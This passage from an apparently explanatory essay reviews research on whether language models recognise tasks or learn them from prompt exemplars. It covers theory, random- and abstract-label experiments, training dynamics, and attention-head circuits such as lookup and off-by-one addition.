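Suppose the hidden function is y = 3x and the exemplar is x = 1, y = 3. Starting from w = 0 with α = 0.25, three steps give w = 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. The predictions for x = 2 are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching the correct answer of 6. The estimate w exists only in the network's activity as it processes the prompt, not in its weights.

A proof that a network can do this doesn't show that training produces such a network, but *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) provides some evidence that it can. A single simplified attention layer, trained on many regression problems, performed identically to one step of gradient descent, even on inputs unlike those it had trained on. This training rewarded only fitting functions, so a model trained on ordinary text may work differently. Even in this experiment, the network learned during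 training how to fit a line and took only the slope from the prompt.

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, combine the two theories. Their training tasks come in groups of similar linear functions, for example one group with slopes near +1 and another with slopes near −1. Exemplars change the probability an ideal learner assigns to each group, which amounts to recognition, and move its estimate of the slope within a group, which amounts to learning.

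The first effect can be much faster. Suppose the groups are equally likely, slopes within a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 1. The true slope is 2, outside the usual range of both groups, and every exemplar is x = 1, y = 2. Judging by the answers alone, one exemplar raises the probability of the positive group from 50% to 98% but moves its estimated slope only from 1 to 1.04. After 100 exemplars, the estimate is 1.8. A test with one or five exemplars would therefore suggest that the learner only recognises tasks, even though it would show learning with 100.

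Lin and Lee's theory also predicts that a few exemplars can make performance worse by pointing to the wrong group, before further exemplars correct the mistake. And it predicts that wrong labels do little harm at first, while they still help to identify the task, but more harm as their number grows and the model starts to fit them. Lin and Lee observed this in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4, among others. The prediction about wrong labels also fits the finding in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* that false rationales did much more harm in long prompts than in short ones. The theory covers only linear functions and a learner with unlimited training data, and its exemplars have no rationales.

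### Exemplars that include the steps

In *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought* (2023), Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues extended function fitting to exemplars with intermediate steps. The task is to imitate a small neural network from examples of its behaviour. An ordinary exemplar gives the network's input and output, while a chain-of-thought exemplar also gives the values in its hidden layer. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can use chain-of-thought exemplars to work through the task one step at a time. At each step, it picks out the relevant parts of every exemplar, fits a function to them and writes the result.

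When the exemplars show the intermediate values, a transformer can learn a two-layer network with d inputs and k hidden units from a number of exemplars on the order of the larger of d and k. Without those values, it needs at least on the order of d × k. With 20 inputs and 20 hidden units, and ignoring constant factors, that is 20 exemplars instead of 400. The transformer needs fewer because it can use the intermediate values to solve for each unit separately, whereas the final output combines all the units.

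Another of their experiments looks more like elicitation. They drew each layer from a fixed set, which a transformer could memorise during training. It could then identify every layer from a single exemplar, without fitting anything. The same kind of exemplar can therefore teach the steps or merely identify them, depending on whether the model already learned those steps in training.

Other theories treat a rationale as a way to divide up the problem. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) bounds the error of each step separately when the steps come before the answer. The bound doesn't apply when the steps come after the answer, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' result for explanations placed there. In the worst case, though, the errors of the steps add up and the advantage disappears. Yang, Li and Wipf (2024), in *An In-Context Learning Theoretic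 Analysis of Chain-of-Thought*, conclude that the hardest step limits the whole chain, so a good rationale should break that step down further.

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* tested a similar prediction on Llama3.2-3B, using seven-digit addition. Some rationales split the sum into six-digit addition, one-digit addition and multiplication by 10, all of which the model could do. Others used intermediate steps that still required seven-digit addition. The first kind raised accuracy substantially. With the second, accuracy was lower than with exemplars that had no rationales, and it fell further as exemplars were added. This looks like a model combining skills it already had in the way the prompt showed. However, the researchers had trained the model on 500,000 samples that used the first decomposition, so the exemplars showing it may only have cued a method the model had practised.

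### Correct, random and abstract labels

Researchers first separated recognition from learning in real language models by changing the labels in classification exemplars. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used three kinds of label in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*.

| Labels | Example for a favourable film review | What a good score requires |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | recognition, learning or both |
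| Random | positive or negative, by chance | recognition |
| Abstract | 1, with the number assigned afresh for each prompt | learning which number goes with which class |

They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights on 16 datasets, using up to 32 exemplars. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight exemplars. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra exemplars, but large ones improved steeply. The largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B needed only 16 exemplars to do as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Learning improved less on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

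These models are now old, and the flat line for random labels may hide some improvement in task recognition. If larger models rely more on how texts are paired with labels, wrong labels should lower their accuracy more, which could cancel out the gain from better recognition.

The abstract labels test a modest kind of learning, because a model that already distinguishes favourable from unfavourable reviews only has to learn which group is labelled 1. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models might be mapping the new labels back to concepts from training, which they say may be "an advanced form" of task recognition.

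Models can also use new labels without learning a rule. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, looked for signs of the task in models' internal activity. In a prompt pairing countries with their capitals, "capital" became the top-ranked word in one middle layer at the label "Berlin". When they replaced the cities with "foo" and "bar", this sign of recognition disappeared. When models failed to recognise a task, they copied the label of a similar exemplar if the prompt contained one, and otherwise tended to repeat the first exemplar's label. Copying from a similar exemplar can produce a good score with abstract labels, so the score alone doesn't show that a model has learned a general rule.

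### How the two develop during training

If recognition and learning are separate abilities, they may develop at different times. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both in models saved at successive stages of training. They tested recognition with random labels and learning with abstract labels, and counted a stage as competitive when one score rose and the other fell, both by more than a percentage point. They defined the intensity of competition as the loss divided by the gain. For example, if learning rose by 4 points while recognition fell by 2, the intensity was 0.5.

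All the models showed some competition, and in some it occurred in more than half of the stages. Within the Pythia family, competition occurred earlier in training in larger models but was less intense on average. Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at in-context learning, with a correlation of −0.59.

That is fairly weak evidence that one ability suppresses the other. Two scores that fluctuate independently will move in opposite directions about half the time, and the team compared only 17 versions of each model. The study lists 11 models, and a correlation of −0.59 across so few models falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

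A practical test by Wang, Tang and colleagues gives better evidence that the abilities are separable. They combined the predictions of two versions of a model, the one best at recognition and the one best at learning. Two small models combined this way outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights. Combining models often helps anyway, but the result at least suggests that a model's final version isn't the best at both.

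### Attention heads for recognition and for learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the parts of a network responsible for recognising a task and for learning one. A transformer processes text in layers, each containing many attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current position. Each head adds a vector to a running total. At the end, the model compares that total with a vector for every word in its vocabulary and gives the closest matches the highest probabilities.

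They gave each head two scores. The recognition score is the length of the part of the head's output that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors, such as those for "positive" and "negative". A high score means that the head promotes or suppresses label words in particular. The learning score measures how far the head favours the correct label over the wrong ones:

(average advantage given to the correct label) / (recognition score).

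A simplified three-dimensional example shows how the scores differ. Let "positive" be (1, 0, 0) and "negative" be (0, 1, 0), with the third dimension standing for everything else. Suppose the correct label is "positive". A head that outputs (2, 2, 0.1) has a recognition score of about 2.8 and a learning score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. A head that outputs (0.5, −0.5, 3) has a lower recognition score, about 0.7, but a higher learning score of 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4.

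The team ranked the heads on seven classification datasets, using eight exemplars per prompt, and then removed the top 3% of each kind from Llama3-8B. Without the recognition heads, the share of replies that used any of the permitted labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10% while accuracy fell by about 30%, so the model still usually gave a permitted label but was worse at choosing the right one.

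Recognition heads attended more to the labels in the exemplars, while learning heads attended mostly to the question being answered. Many of the recognition heads were the same across datasets, whereas the learning heads varied more.

The team also changed the exemplars, and the results matched their expectations. When they scrambled the letters of the exemplar texts, leaving no usable link between text and label, removing the learning heads barely affected performance, but removing the recognition heads still greatly reduced it. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as 0 and 1, removing the learning heads still reduced performance, while removing the original recognition heads had little effect.

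The second result addresses the doubt that the learning heads might not be learning from the exemplars. With ordinary labels, a head could favour "positive" after a good review because of the model's training alone, but the pairing of inputs with arbitrary labels has to come from the prompt. But the result also suggests that the recognition heads promote particular groups of words, rather than identifying whatever labels a task uses.

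Yang, Cho and Inoue then added the heads' outputs to the activity of a model that had received no exemplars. On classification, the recognition heads' outputs restored accuracy to about the level that exemplars gave, and the learning heads' outputs helped less. When the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment, the learning heads helped most, as judged by another language model. Finding the short list of permitted answers solves much of a classification problem, but a free-form task has no such list. Rationales are also free-form text, so this result may be more relevant to chain-of-thought prompts than the classification results, though a 30-word review needs no sequence of dependent steps.

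### A lookup and an extra step

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how models use labels they can't have known beforehand. They tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on sentences followed by invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after unpleasant ones. They found that the models build a kind of lookup table. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers record the class of each sentence at the position of its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers attend to positions with a matching class and copy the labels stored there.

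To establish this, they used pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and moved activity from one to the other. Replacing an exemplar's sentence with one from the opposite class changed the model's preference for the correct label by 2.87 on a logarithmic scale. In a control, replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed the preference by only 0.08. The table therefore stores the class of the sentence before each label, and the sentence's other content has almost no influence on the answer. The models learned from the prompt which label went with which class, but they could already distinguish the classes. When the labels were ordinary words, part of the models' preference came from the words' meanings and arose outside the lookup circuit.

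Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task with two steps, adding two numbers and then adding 1 to the sum. The exemplars show sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, so the answer to 3 + 3 should be 7. All six models they tested could learn the task from exemplars, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight of them.

In Gemma-2 9B, they found that early layers compute the ordinary sum. At each exemplar's answer, one group of heads detects that the answer differs from the expected one, and a second group carries the difference to the new problem. The heads in the second group produce the shift together, and none of them adds 1 alone. For example, one promotes the number above the ordinary sum, while another suppresses the number below it.

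With 16 exemplars, the model solved 86% of the altered sums. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with their outputs for ordinary addition. The score fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The same mechanism contributed to other tasks, including addition in base 8.

This is good evidence that exemplars can change a procedure by adding a step to it. The model had learned addition in training, and the prompt led it to add 1 afterwards. It had surely learned to add 1 in training too, so the prompt supplied only the combination of the two. That fits the view that exemplars show a model how to combine known skills, and in this case both accounts are partly right.

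### Tracing a worked solution

Most of this evidence comes from tasks where the model answers with a single label or number. Off-by-one addition has two steps, but the exemplars don't show them, and the model completes both internally. In a worked solution, by contrast, the model has to choose a step, write it down, use the result and stop at the right point.

A few studies have looked inside models as they reason in writing. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies attention heads that read rules and facts during a written deduction, and others in deeper layers that combine this information to determine the next step. Many heads serve several of these functions. The study doesn't show whether a model took its procedure from an exemplar.

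Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, moved internal features from a run with a chain-of-thought prompt into a run with a plain prompt. On GSM8K problems, this raised the probability of the correct answer in a model with 2.8 billion weights but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. This result, like He and colleagues' work on triggering reasoning, suggests that some of a prompt's effect passes through identifiable features. Neither result shows whether those features carry a method or only a signal to reason.

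A researcher could use paired prompts like Gao and Gao's to test whether a model learns a procedure from the rationales or only recognises the task. The two prompts would contain the same addition problems, but the rationales would carry at ten in one and at nine in the other. While the model works on a new sum after the first prompt, the researcher could replace its activity at the exemplars' carrying steps with activity from the second. If the model then starts to carry at nine, it is taking that rule from the rationales. If it writes the same steps as before, the rationales may be serving only as a cue. The researcher would also have to show that the model can't add in base 9 when told to, because otherwise the exemplars could be selecting a procedure it already knew.
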